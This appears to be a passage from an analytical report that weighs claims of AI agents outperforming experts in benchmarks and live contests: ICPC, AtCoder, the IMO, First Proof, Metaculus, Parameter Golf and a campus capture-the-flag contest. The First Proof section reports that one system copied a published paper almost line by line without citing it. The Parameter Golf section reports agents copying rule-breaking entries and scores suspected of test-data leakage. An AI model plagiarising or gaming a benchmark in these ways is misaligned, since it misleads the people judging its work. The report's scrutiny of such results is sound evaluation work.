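Across 900 runs by ten of the agents, 45.5% of the validated successes came from turning the scientific question into a familiar kind of prediction problem. It is useful to know when a standard method outperforms a specialised one, but some of the 16 wins may reflect weak published methods more than the agent's ability. Ellington and colleagues' simple methods sometimes beat published deep-learning models, which is a reason to expect this. The most common cause of failure was a poor choice of method (45.1%), followed by too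 little computing power (24.4%).

Another way to compare an agent with published work is to rerun the researchers' own program. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) does this for most of its tasks, which come from 13 areas of computing. The judge uses the researchers' released code, hidden from the agent, as the human reference. The final scoring includes inputs held back until then. Rerunning the reference avoids comparing an old score with a result on a new test. However, the released code may still be in the model's training data, and new inputs don't prevent the model from recalling how the program works.

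### The report of 86 wins in 100

A much larger claim appeared on 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model beat an expert's program on 86 of 100 tasks, 72 of them by more than five points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat the expert's program on 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each system started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it using supplied development data. The final score was based on hidden test cases.

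The only source found so far for this claim is a brief news article, which leaves out most of the facts needed to judge it, including the name of the benchmark and who ran it. A short search of preprints and news did not find the original study.

| | NatureBench | The 86-of-100 test |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the tasks | Papers from 2022 to 2025 | Not stated |
| Network access | No web search | Not stated |
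| Hidden tests | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's starting point | Data and a description, without the published method | A working program |
| Human opponent | A published result that claimed to be the best | An expert solution; the effort behind it is not stated |
| What counts as a win | A normalised margin above 0.1 | Any higher score |

The hidden tests prevent a system from winning with a program that works only on the development data. They don't help if the system remembers a better solution or finds one online, so the age of the tasks and whether the system has network access matter.

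EconoTimes points out that each system attempted each task only once, so nobody knows how repeatable the results are. This seriously limits any claim about a single task but matters little for the total. If the runs are independent, repeating all 100 would typically change the count of 86 by no more than three or four. A single attempt also means that the developers did not pick the best of several runs.

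The largest gap in the evidence is how hard the experts tried to get a high score. Scientists usually write a program to get a correct answer for their own research, and many stop once it is accurate and fast enough. A system that spends 12 hours raising one score may beat such a program even if the program's author could have made the same improvement in an afternoon. If the experts had competed for the highest score with the same data and the same 12 hours, 86 wins would be remarkable. All four systems beat the expert on most tasks, but that could have happened whether or not the experts were trying for the highest score.

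The significance of a win also depends on where the starting program came from. If a system started from the expert's own solution, any small improvement would count as a win, and the result would show that agents can refine expert work, not that they can outperform experts on the same problem. A win means more if the starting program was much weaker than the expert's, because the system had to improve it further.

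Because of these differences, the gap between 17.8% on NatureBench and 86% is not a reliable measure of progress from Claude Opus 4.7 to 5.5. The newer model may well be much better, but it faced different tasks, started with a working program and needed only a higher score to win.

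## Live contests with new problems

Solutions from an old leaderboard or a published paper were finished before the agent started, so they had time to spread. In a live contest, the organisers keep the problems secret and release them to agents and people at the same moment. The agent can't have learned the official solution in training and can't find it online during the run, because nobody has published it yet.

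Live contests with new problems are the only single safeguard against contamination through both training and retrieval. A knowledge cutoff addresses only training, and blocking the network addresses only retrieval. A contest's start time is public, so anyone can check it without access to the model or its training data. If the organisers also announce the agent's entry beforehand, the developer can't hide a loss.

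### What new problems leave open

Contest organisers sometimes repeat an existing problem without knowing it, as happened with the 2025 AIME. Even a problem that is new in every detail may be solvable with a method from a published paper.

Network access matters less in a live contest than in a retrospective test, because the web has no solutions to new problems. But an agent can still find related papers and old problems online, and a person could use the connection to help it. Organisers can't simply disconnect most agents, because the underlying model runs on the developer's servers.

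Contest rules usually limit time but not computing power. A developer can run many copies of a model in parallel, while a contestant works alone or in a small team.

The number of submissions matters because each verdict from the judge provides information and each extra attempt raises the chance of a lucky success. A penalty for wrong answers offsets these advantages only if it can change the ranking.

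Finally, readers need to know who ran the agent and who paid for the event. If the developer operates its own system, outsiders must rely on the developer's claim that nobody helped it. A sponsor may also influence the format.

### Twelve problems in Baku

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a world championship for university teams of three. At the 2025 World Finals, teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12.

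The official scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) shows that the best human team, St Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, while the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved ten each. NEERC (2025), the site of a regional ICPC organiser, also reports that the champions solved 11, one of them two minutes before the end. OpenAI's lead over the best students was therefore one problem.

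According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), OpenAI says its system received the same PDF as the students, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. The company also says it trained none of the models specifically for the contest. But the scoreboard lists 139 university teams and no AI system, so OpenAI's score of 12 is not part of the official standings. The article gives no figure for computing power and does not mention network access.

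OpenAI's system solved 11 problems with answers from GPT-5. An experimental model solved the last one, on the ninth submission. Judging by the scoreboard totals, each rejected attempt on a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's time. Time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, so the eight rejections would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's time without changing its place. With a single attempt per problem, the system might have solved 11, the same number as St Petersburg.

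The students could resubmit just as freely. St Petersburg made 21 submissions for its 11 problems. The University of Illinois tried problem G 16 times without solving it, so resubmitting evidently isn't enough when a team lacks the right idea.

By Google's account, its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the 12 problems, including problem C, which no human team solved. That total would still have placed it behind St Petersburg, so a system can solve a problem that no student team solves without being the best contestant overall.

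OpenAI may also have helped pay for the event. A commenter in the forum thread *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results* (pykello, 2025) named OpenAI and Huawei as the event's "Diamond Sponsors", though a forum comment is weak evidence.

### ALE-Agent's win and its record

AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest on 14 December 2025 in which ALE-Agent finished ahead of 804 people, is better documented. Sakana AI links to AtCoder's final standings and the agent's full contest history, including its losses, and has published the agent's logs.

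Contestants had to write a program that plans production by choosing which machines to upgrade and in what order. Some machines make apples, and others make machines. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, expected good entries to draft a plan with a method such as greedy search, which takes whatever looks best at each step. They would then refine the plan by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck.

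ALE-Agent followed that outline but also assigned a value to machines that were not yet running, and its annealing step could rebuild large parts of the plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said that the human runner-up had also used such large changes, but that the agent's greater variety of them seemed to have given it the edge. The agent can't have copied a write-up of this contest, and its solution differed from the one the author had in mind. It built that solution from standard techniques, but human contestants learn those too.

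The agent's speed is a more serious qualification, because one person could not test ideas as quickly on any budget. In four hours the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. The whole run cost about $1,300, a small sum for a company. Nochide thought people still reasoned more accurately about the greedy step, and that the agent's advantage came from combining a language model's reasoning with an overwhelming number of trials.

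ALE-Agent had often ranked highly in earlier contests but had never won one, and its rating was equivalent to about 66th place among active users. That record suggests that the agent is strong but did unusually well in this contest. The short format probably helped. Iwata said that the agent had often reached the top ranks by implementing the expected solution very well, especially in short contests, and AtCoder's heuristic contests can last up to two weeks. However, the latest version also extracts lessons from each round of attempts and uses them in the next, so older results may understate its current ability. Sakana AI says that AI does not yet always match top human contestants.

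Sakana AI had developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, the contests' organiser, and entered by special permission. It did not say in its account whether the two models could search the web during the contest.

### The AtCoder finals in 2025 and 2026

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have a smaller but much stronger field. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI entered only the heuristic division in 2025, and its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division. Its system led for most of the ten hours but finished second to Dębiak. *AI loses in coding duel* (heise online, 2025) reports that Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, had apparently hardly slept during several competitions over three days.

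A year later, OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour human contestants, but Dębiak wrote that OpenAI's system had "completely demolished" them. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

The heuristic rules also limited what an entrant could gain from repeated submission. AtCoder made contestants wait five minutes between submissions. It based the final ranking on inputs it had not used during the contest and counted only each contestant's last valid submission, so no one could submit many programs and keep the one with the luckiest final score.

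Contestants in the algorithm division had seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists the five problems at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, so OpenAI's 8,300 was the maximum. The runner-up's 4,300 matches the two 900-point problems plus one worth 2,500. The Decoder reports that no finalist solved problem C or E, so the runner-up's third problem must have been D.

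Dębiak considered D and E unusually hard, even for AtCoder. OpenAI's system solved A, B and C quickly, needed about three hours for D, and finished E last. None of the 12 finalists solved C, but that doesn't show it was beyond them. They may have spent their time on D, which was worth 1,000 points more.

Even if all 12 programmers had tried as hard as they could on C and still failed, up to 22% of programmers at this level might be able to solve it in the time allowed, by the calculation applied earlier to panels of experts. But the overall margin of 4,000 points is far too wide for luck to be a likely explanation.

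The system made several failed attempts at D and E. Each wrong answer adds five minutes to a contestant's time, and time is used only to break ties, so these attempts could not have affected the result.

Outsiders know less about the system itself. The claim that it had no internet access comes from a livestream comment by Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, the company that won. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. The Decoder's report does not give the amount.

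That company also sponsored the finals in both years. AtCoder (2025) named OpenAI as a sponsor and as the human finalists' opponent in the same announcement. The choice of a heuristic problem that favoured people suggests that the sponsor did not control every decision. The finalists also had good reason to try, since first prize in the heuristic division was 1,000,000 yen and a winner who also beat the AI would have received another 600,000.

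### Perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad

Several companies' models have reportedly scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems. The reports fall into two groups, depending on who graded the proofs.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also reports a perfect score for Huawei's system Celia, and says that the IMO's organisers graded both systems. For the claim about grading, Jurnalul quotes RedNote but not the IMO.

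The other four perfect scores come from tests by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI himself, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the proofs. Jurnalul notes that much of the international press treated all six scores as equivalent.

A language model is a poor substitute for the official olympiad graders, because a proof fails if one step doesn't follow, and a model may accept a step that merely sounds right. The model graders may also have favoured Anthropic's model, which is from the same family as they are. Das's scores also need a date and a record of network access, because people discuss olympiad solutions openly after the contest.

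Even under the official procedure, the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, when 666 contestants had already seen them. The companies had to return solutions by a strict deadline without human intervention. The safeguard thus depends on the deadline and on the ban on outside help, and the ban is hard to enforce if a company runs its own model.

The two systems tied with seven contestants who also scored 42, the maximum, so the exam can't be used to rank them against each other. The systems still clearly improved on the 2025 results, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35, below the five contestants with perfect scores.

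### Ten research problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, avoids most of these doubts by running the AI systems itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose proofs they had not published. The organisers tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June and published the problems on 10 June.

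The organisers also tried to keep the solutions from leaking during preparation. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except in a preliminary trial on services that promised not to retain the data. The organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of that trial because it was not available on those terms. They dropped one candidate problem after a model reduced it to a known result, and another after a search found a paper from which it followed quickly.

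First Proof ran each system on its own rented machines, with one try at each problem and a limit of 24 hours for the whole set. The systems could use the internet to call their models and fetch some material, such as papers. About 30 specialists graded the proofs, with code names hiding which system had written each one. At least two referees judged each proof, which passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

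Together, the four systems produced passing proofs for seven of the ten problems. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that lets ChatGPT consult other companies' models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) credits it with six problems. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives six or seven, because some proofs fell on the border between minor and major revisions. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem.

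ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five, at a cost of $117 for the ten problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for the nine problems in its log, about 27 times as much. The harness produced roughly two more proofs for that extra money, so scores alone would be a poor way to compare the two systems.

**Some of the ideas behind the new solutions had already been published.** Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, contributed a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had worked on off and on for about four years and settled in a 2025 paper. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. One copied parts of the paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it.

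The systems had to recognise which paper was relevant and rework its proof for a different kind of map, which takes skill, but the paper already contained the hardest idea. Another problem, on random processes, gave better evidence of originality. One system proved the result by a route that impressed the referees and differed from that of the human authors, who had needed four to five weeks.

No person took the test, although Castelvecchi's headline says that humans outperformed AI. Every problem came from somebody who had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten by construction. Those solutions took anywhere from a few hours to several months. A specialist in one field would probably have failed to solve most of the other nine problems in 24 hours.

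The results also don't measure the best systems of the time, because First Proof admitted only models that the public could use. This rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the project money, but the blind grading limited what a donor could gain, and OpenAI's entry came third of four.

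The blind grading and controlled runs were new. In a February 2026 trial, First Proof had posted ten other problems and let anyone work on them for a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six, but the project did not formally grade the answers. The organisers also couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had guided the systems. According to Howlett, companies' internal systems did far better than their public models in that round, but outsiders were least able to check those results. The similar totals from February and June don't show whether AI improved in between, because the problems, systems and standards of proof were different. First Proof planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

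### Forecasts of events that had not happened

In a forecasting contest, even the organisers don't know the answers. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, says this is why its questions resist contamination. A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, and the outcome isn't stored anywhere for it to find.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Question topics included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

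The scoring rewards persistence as well as judgement, because the most points go to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest. A bot can reread the news on every question all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how an agent from the AI forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one cup question and watched Vatican newsletters for another. The human entrants shared a prize of $5,000, which gave them little reason to match that effort over four months.

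They were not necessarily the world's best forecasters either. In February, Metaculus had reported that its professional forecasters still led AI systems and projected that they would until mid-2027. Telling the Future calls the cups "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author works with Preseen, which competes in them.

Other results make it less likely that the win was luck. Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems only. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a changing set of questions about future events.

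The finding may not extend to other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Such a question might ask how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The cup also had a four-month horizon, so it didn't test forecasts over several years.

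### Who checked what

| Event | What was checked, and by whom | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | ICPC published the human standings. By OpenAI's account, an official judge marked its programs. | OpenAI's total, which the standings omit; computing power; network access |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | AtCoder scored the entry and publishes the agent's full record. Sakana AI published logs and costs. | Whether the models could search the web |
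| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | AtCoder set the problems and scored both divisions. | The lack of internet access; computing power; the absence of human help |
| IMO 2026, RedNote and Huawei | The IMO's organisers graded the proofs, according to Jurnalul. | The IMO's own confirmation; the absence of human help |
| IMO 2026, four other models | Claude-based agents graded the proofs in Das's test. | Whether human graders would agree; the date of the test; network access |
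| First Proof, February 2026 | Mathematicians discussed the answers informally. | Correctness of some proofs; the amount of human help |
| First Proof, June 2026 | First Proof ran the systems, and specialists graded the proofs without knowing their source. | How much the proofs owed to uncited papers; how unreleased models would have done |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Metaculus scored the forecasts against events. | How hard the human entrants tried; whether the best forecasters would have lost |

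## Contests in which agents and people share tools or ideas

In the AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system and the 12 finalists worked separately on the same problems. In many other contests, people steer the agents, human entrants use AI assistants, and agents read what their rivals have published. An AI win in such a contest may mean only that one mixture of human and machine work beat another.

Some projects deliberately combine the work of people and agents. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an effort to reduce the resources a quantum computer needs for a calculation, using an approach it calls "open autoresearch". Teams of people and agents pick an existing solution from a shared repository, change it and submit the result to an automatic grader. They can also read the records of earlier attempts, including the failures. Such a project has no purely human entries for an agent to beat, so it makes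 more sense to ask what the agents added.

To answer that, an outsider needs to know who had the idea, who turned it into a working program, how often a person intervened and which earlier entry the work started from, but a leaderboard usually gives only a name and a score.

### The rules of Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's terms. Entrants competed to train the best small language model. The program and compressed model together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 processors. More than 1,000 people took part and made over 2,000 submissions, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

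The score was the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p* / number of bytes

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a 12-byte text consists of three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/16, 1/32 and 1/8. They cost 4, 5 and 3 bits, and the score is 12/12 = 1. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244.

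In Parameter Golf, entrants submitted their work as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project on GitHub). Anyone could read a rival's pull request and build on it during the contest. This would be search-time contamination on a benchmark, but it was a normal way to compete in Parameter Golf. A knowledge cutoff or a blocked network therefore doesn't change what an agent's success there means.

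### Seven records, but not the best score

Aiden, an agent from Weco, the company behind AIDE, was credited with more records than any other entrant. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang (2026) says that Aiden set seven of the 47 records OpenAI accepted, while the next contributor set three. Jiang is Weco's chief executive, and these are the company's own figures.

Other counts differ. Aiden's builder, who files the agent's entries under his own GitHub name, dexhunter, puts the total at 46 records. He credits the runner-up with two in one place and three in another. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed 2,037 pull requests and counted 61 verified leaderboard entries, perhaps because they included some from outside the record track. If Aiden did set seven records, its share was between 11% and 15%. It set more than any other contributor, but the others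 together set at least 39.

Aiden did not have the best final score. Its best was 1.0645, according to dexhunter. Runpod, which supplied the contest's computing power, names codemath3000 as the winner with 1.0565 in *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. This is probably the entry that Paudel and Sheshappanavar list as 1.057, which arrived on 1 May and which OpenAI accepted after the deadline. The best verified score within the deadline was 1.058.

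The gap of 0.008 between Aiden and the winner is small compared with the total improvement of 0.168 since the start. But it is more than twice the average improvement per record, since the 47 records each lowered the score by less than 0.004 on average.

Under the March rules, as Mintlify gives them, an entrant also had to supply enough repeated runs to show the improvement at *p* < 0.01, so that a lucky run would not count as a record. The rules also set a minimum improvement of roughly 0.0072. The average step was about half that, so OpenAI must have made exceptions or accepted several entries that had each beaten the same earlier record.

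Counting records favours an entrant who publishes every small gain as soon as it qualifies. Someone who saves up five improvements and submits them together gets only one record for the same progress. A large improvement also counts the same as a small one. Early in the contest, entrants found that they could lower the score by 0.032, about as much as nine average records combined, without changing the model, just by giving it more of the preceding text during the test.

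OpenAI reports that the vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI agents in their work, and the contributor with three records may have used one too. The seven-to-three count therefore compares Aiden, which Weco describes as autonomous, with people who probably also used agents.

The entrants' resources also differed. Jiang says Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days on a single H100 machine, or one every 24 minutes. He puts this at no more than 4% of the contest's visible computing power, which is a modest share for 15% of the records but a large amount for one entrant. Runpod says participants redeemed 2,700 credit codes and spent $249,550 through them, or about $92 per code. Some people will have paid for more themselves, but few could have kept such a machine busy for three weeks.

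### Where Aiden's ideas came from

Jiang traced the ideas behind Aiden's records and found that almost all of them came from people, through research papers, rivals' entries or the NanoGPT speedrun community. Aiden also picked up ideas that people had abandoned, such as one that a participant had noted was too difficult to implement. Only a small fraction of the ideas were Aiden's own, and these came from its efforts to stay within the size limit.

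One record shows how the work was divided:

1. Aiden took a technique called gated attention from a paper on Alibaba's Qwen models. It lowered the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680, but the extra parameters pushed the file over 16 megabytes, so the result was invalid.
2. To make room, Aiden stored the model's numbers less precisely. The file now fitted, but the score went back to 1.0718.
3. Another participant published CaseOps, a new way of handling capital letters when splitting text into tokens. Aiden added it, kept experimenting for about five days and reached 1.0655.

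It's hard to say how much of the final improvement was Aiden's, because its two changes and the CaseOps tokenizer worked better together than separately. Before CaseOps, Aiden's changes had lowered the score by only 0.0001, which suggests the tokenizer was responsible for nearly all of the improvement. Jiang's chart supports another reasonable way to divide the credit. It puts the community's own result at 1.0678. If that result used CaseOps without Aiden's changes, CaseOps accounts for 0.0041 of the improvement, and combining it with Aiden's changes accounts for another 0.0023.

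Jiang concludes that Aiden is strong at finding, implementing and combining ideas, and that this kind of execution is usually the bottleneck in research. His example supports the first claim. It also suggests that the agent would have had a harder time without hundreds of people trying things in public.

Jiang measures influence with the h-index, which academics apply to papers. Aiden's was 10, meaning at least ten of its pull requests had at least ten citations each, and the next-highest contributor's was 7. Jiang did not explain in the talk how he counted citations. In this contest, anyone who wanted to break the record had good reason to start from the current one, so a frequent record-holder would collect citations even if its ideas came from elsewhere.

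Ranking contributors by original ideas could produce quite a different order. aquariouseworkman, who had three records, introduced two lightweight ways of giving a model information about neighbouring tokens, which OpenAI describes as new mechanisms built from scratch. Using a keyword search, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found one in 548 of 1,810 submissions and the other in 635. Such counts are approximate, but roughly a third of submissions seem to have used each idea.

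### Dividing the credit

OpenAI acknowledges that agents created new problems for attribution, reviewing and scoring. Many submissions were small changes to existing top entries, and this spread both good and bad ideas. When an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and continued in the same invalid direction. At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, so OpenAI built a bot to flag suspicious ones for human review.

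Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9, about 3% of all submissions with a usable score, because they suspected that information from the test text had leaked into them. OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, so the official records are much more trustworthy than the scores entrants reported.

One of the nine record-track entries that OpenAI highlighted came from Aiden, but OpenAI credits it to the account dexhunter and mentions neither Aiden nor Weco. OpenAI also names the person whose earlier entry Aiden's extended. For another of the nine, it says that the contributor combined two earlier entries and "likely" a third, so the organiser could not always tell where an idea had come from. By contrast, between late 2025 and early 2026, the official history of the NanoGPT speedrun credited four records to an agent together with a human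 co-contributor.

The size of a contribution also depends on what an evaluator compares it with. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* records which entries built on which. Entry 1514 scored 1.0798, improving the record by 0.0012 from the previous milestone in the list, which scored 1.0810. But its creator had started from an older entry that scored 1.0828, so they improved the code they began with by 0.0030.

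Timing also makes it hard to tell what improved a score. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average score of submissions that used a technique with the average of those that did not. GPTQ, a method of compressing a trained model, appeared to improve the score by 0.155, but the advantage disappeared when they looked only at the 429 submissions with scores below 1.10. Entrants who used GPTQ tended to submit late, when they could also copy everything else that worked. Any agent or person who joins late has the same advantage, so a good score is weak evidence of what that entrant contributed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar attribute the contest's overall improvement to cumulative work by the community rather than a single breakthrough.

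*ScientistOne* (2026) took this kind of borrowing further by giving its research agent the official leaderboard solutions up to 27 April, three days before the deadline, and asking it to improve on them. This tests whether an agent can extend the work of a large community. Measuring how much an agent depends on that community would require giving one agent only OpenAI's starting model and the published literature, then comparing its progress with that of an identical agent that can also read the entries.

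### Agents alongside a student security contest

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve computer-security puzzles and earn points for each hidden code they recover. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held such a contest on a university campus and ran autonomous agents on the same puzzles.

The agents ran at the same time as the live 24-hour contest. Its 17 puzzles were new and unpublished, so a solution could leak only if a contestant posted it before the contest ended.

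Tang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of four harnesses and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The best combination solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees.

They identified the best of the 12 set-ups after seeing the scores, so the second place belongs to a set-up chosen in hindsight. Its harness solved 12 puzzles with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 and only three with the older Haiku 3.5. Someone who had to choose beforehand could easily have picked Opus and finished lower. However, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, solved 11 with Sonnet 4.5, so the strong result did not depend on one unusual harness.

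The agent's opponents varied in experience. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, and 34 of those were undergraduates. Seventeen had never entered such a contest, and three rated as experts on the researchers' scale. The organisers designed the puzzles to be slightly harder than those at a typical university event. Second place against these opponents is a good result, but it doesn't show how the agent would do against professional teams.

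The people in the study could also use an AI assistant that the researchers provided, with a choice of models. Teams gave it more of the work as the contest went on, and many ended up delegating whole puzzles, so part of the human score came from language models. Tang and colleagues think that poor prompts and missing context often held these teams back, while the autonomous agents could write their own prompts and choose their own tools. Many participants complained that the assistant's faulty reasoning had wasted their time. An agent that beats people who use an assistant badly might not beat the same people if they used it well, or even if they worked without it.

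The researchers then asked the developers of the best agent to try again on the five puzzles it had failed, with people watching and stepping in. On one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that its environment could not display. A specialist steered it away from that approach, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and prompted it to look further. With such help, the agent solved two more puzzles, which raised its score to 5,700, above every human team.

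That first place is much weaker evidence than the autonomous second place. The developers already knew which puzzles the agent had failed and could concentrate on those, an advantage no team in the contest had. If they did this after the event, they may also have had access to solutions. But the experiment does show how much a little expert guidance can help, since a few hints turned two failures into successes.

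### Which results concern an agent working alone

The second-place finish by an autonomous agent is the clearest evidence here of what an agent can do by itself, although the set-up was chosen in hindsight and the competitors were inexperienced.

Aiden's records belong partly in the same category. Weco says the agent chose its experiments, ran them and decided which results were good enough to submit. OpenAI confirmed that the submitted models worked, but its checks did not cover how much Weco's staff guided the agent. The records are good evidence that an agent can do weeks of useful engineering when a community supplies ideas, but not that it could have replaced that community.

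The score of 5,700 came from assisted work. So did a Kaggle win in March 2026, described by NVIDIA, in which a person directed several agents. Such a win can show that agents make a skilled person more productive. To measure by how much, an evaluator would need to know what the person could do without the agents and what the agents could do without the person. Tang and colleagues note that Hack The Box organised its Neurogrid contest explicitly around deploying AI agents. The same difficulty arises in contests like this, because a team's result also depends on the people who chose the agent and set it up.

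AgentDS, the data-science competition in which 29 teams made successful submissions, compared human teams that were free to use AI with AI agents working alone. The organisers scored the AI-only systems after the contest, so the comparison is also retrospective. If the human teams do better under these conditions, human judgement still adds something to what an agent produces, but the result doesn't show that people without AI would beat the agent. If the agent does better, it has beaten people who could have used a similar model, most likely because they used it badly or had too little time.
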